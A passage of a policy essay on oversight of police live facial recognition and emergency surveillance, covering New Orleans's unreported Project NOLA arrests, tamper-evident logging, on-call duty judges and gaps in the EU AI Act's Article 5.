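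New Orleans shows why that matters even without hackers. A private camera network called Project NOLA sent the city's police live alerts about people on its watchlist. According to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*, at least 34 arrests followed the alerts between early 2023 and April 2025, but none appeared in the quarterly reports that a city ordinance requires. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an American Civil Liberties Union article, reports that officers had used the network through their own phones. It also reports that emails show them still sending the network photographs in November 2025, seven months after a supposed pause. The police department dismissed complaints, arguing that sending a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition.

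A log on police computers would have recorded none of this. The law would have to cover any system that sends police matches, including a private one, and officers would have to record in each arrest file whether a match led them to the person arrested. The problem extends beyond New Orleans. Liberty's response also cites a finding that Met computers accessed PimEyes, a private face search engine, 2,337 times in three months.

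When cameras scan faces constantly, the log should count each addition to the watchlist as a new use. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the New Orleans system could produce millions of scans for each quarterly report, and a separate request for each face is unnecessary. But if the cameras never switch off, counting activations would produce only one entry for the whole year.

Police may object that an outside log would reveal secret operations, but Frankle and colleagues designed a system that largely answers this. Judges, police and companies post a "commitment" to a shared ledger that nobody can alter. The commitment fixes a document's contents without disclosing them, like a sealed envelope. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof then shows that a request for data matches a judge's order without revealing either. In their tests, the system ran fast enough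 for the whole American federal judiciary, which has about 900 judges.

They concede that technology alone cannot force anyone to record events truthfully, so software should make the entries whenever possible. But matching the entries against a register kept by the court itself would catch some lies. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. The forged orders would have had no counterpart in the court's register.

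### Putting a judge on call

The main alternative to improving after-the-fact review is to reduce the need for it by making a judge available day and night. Utah's judges take about three minutes to read a typical warrant application, so electronic review is fast enough for many cases that police now treat as emergencies.

A single duty judge in each country, with a deputy for busy nights, could handle the requests. Britain's agencies obtained 829 urgent interception and hacking warrants in 2024, a little over two a day. The Dutch services made about one emergency request every three days in 2025.

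Some evidence suggests that people follow a rule better when approval has to come first. The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says* reports that in the cases the auditors reviewed, the agencies had obtained the search warrants they needed, and the orders they missed were in urgent cases. The Department of Justice reports that requiring a lawyer's approval before large batches of FBI searches "almost eliminated" one type of error. However, the agents using stingrays were confused about which order they needed, and the department was describing its own lawyers, who are not judges.

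Speed can also reduce care. One Utah judge approved a night-time search in 46 seconds, on an affidavit that takes more than ten minutes to read at average speed. A duty judge woken at three in the morning because a child is missing would probably be no more careful. Police might also delay a weak request until a lenient judge came on duty, as some Utah officers did. Bar-Gill and Friedman want to stop this by not letting officers choose their judge, but officers could still time their requests if the rota were published.

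A two-stage procedure would reduce these risks. The officer would call the duty judge before starting, explain the danger and get a provisional answer within minutes. A different judge would then review the full file within a day or two, since the first might be reluctant to admit a mistake. Recording the call would preserve the reasons the officer gave before anyone knew what the cameras would find.

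Canada's Supreme Court was right that police also need time to gather facts. A call cannot replace that work and can only ensure that an independent person hears the facts police already have. Police should not have to call while a gunman is still shooting, and the emergency route would remain for cases like that.

The obstacle is more likely to be money than technology. Germany's Constitutional Court took 18 years and a second ruling to specify the hours when a judge must be reachable. Britain cut its commissioners' working days by 23 percent in 2024.

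### How the AI Act measures up

| Feature | What the AI Act provides for live searches | What national law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow emergency | Three purposes; earlier approval must have been impossible | Hours when a reviewer must be reachable |
| Ruling on urgency | Police must explain why they could not ask earlier, but approval does not depend on it | A separate written ruling |
| Automatic stop | Only after a refusal | A decision within a day of the request, or the cameras stop |
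| Deletion of derived material | Covers only the system's data, results and outputs | Rules on custody photographs and evidence from stops |
| Penalty for not applying | Breaks the ban, but is not a separate offence | Loss of access to the system |
| Notification | Authorities, not the people scanned | A reference number for everyone stopped |
| Separate figures | Not required | A yearly count of emergency starts and their outcomes |
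| Technical expert | Not required | A yearly technical review |
| Advocate | Not required | An advocate with a right of appeal |
| Log matching | Logs from December 2027; no matching | Outside logging from the first deployment |

The Act does well on the first feature and only partly meets several others. Article 5 requires police to request authorisation within 24 hours, a stricter limit than in most of the laws compared, but a fast request helps less when the decision can take a week. For long searches, the most serious gap is therefore the lack of a deadline for the decision. The lack of a ruling on urgency and the narrow deletion rule matter more for short searches, which end before anyone reads the request.

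Until the rules on logs apply, the Act's best protection against uses that police never submit for authorisation is the notice they must send to two authorities after every use. These notices cannot replace a log, because they come from the police.

Liberty, which usually argues for tighter limits on police surveillance, considers that the 24-hour exception "strikes a reasonable balance". That is a fair judgement of the trade-off between speed and permission, but it depends on national laws filling the gaps, which Article 5(5) allows them to do by permitting stricter rules.

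### Deterrent or seal of approval?

The best argument for late review is that it deters officers from starting surveillance they can't justify. An officer who wants to switch on the cameras knows that a judge will read the reasons the next day, and that a refusal may mean losing the data and will reach a superior. The officer therefore drops the weak cases, and the judge receives only strong ones. Bar-Gill and Friedman expect prior warrants to have the same effect, since police will not request what they know a judge will refuse. On this view, a refusal rate of 1 percent could be a sign that review is working.

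Some evidence is consistent with this. The urgent share of British interception warrants did not rise between 2017 and 2024, although the commissioners' new veto gave agencies a reason to start surveillance before it was approved. An officer who expected the commissioners to approve everything would have had little reason to avoid the urgent route.

The best argument against late review is that it changes how surveillance looks without changing how much of it there is. The judge decides after the search has happened, so refusing means declaring police conduct unlawful, perhaps after an arrest that everybody welcomes, whereas approving takes only a signature. Approval then protects the officers from criticism and strengthens the evidence in court. The FBI's blanket letters had a similar effect without a judge, by covering hundreds of unexamined requests with a signed document.

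A legislature may also grant a surveillance power because the law promises that a judge will review its use. Without that promise, Parliament might not let police scan crowds at all, so a weak safeguard could lead to more surveillance than no safeguard. This is the most serious form of the objection, and statistics cannot settle it because nobody can observe what law would have passed without the promise.

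The two arguments make different predictions about how often officers will skip review. If they take the reviewer seriously, they should rarely skip it, but if the review is mainly for show, they should skip it whenever they expect nobody to notice. Nobody kept a reliable list for the FBI's exigent letters, and later searches found no legal demand for 61 percent of the phone numbers. New Orleans police reported none of the 34 known arrests. Among the FBI searches that Justice Department lawyers now check one by one, about half a percent lacked approval. That figure concerns approval in advance and comes from a different kind of work, but the gap is so large that the chance of detection probably explains part of it.
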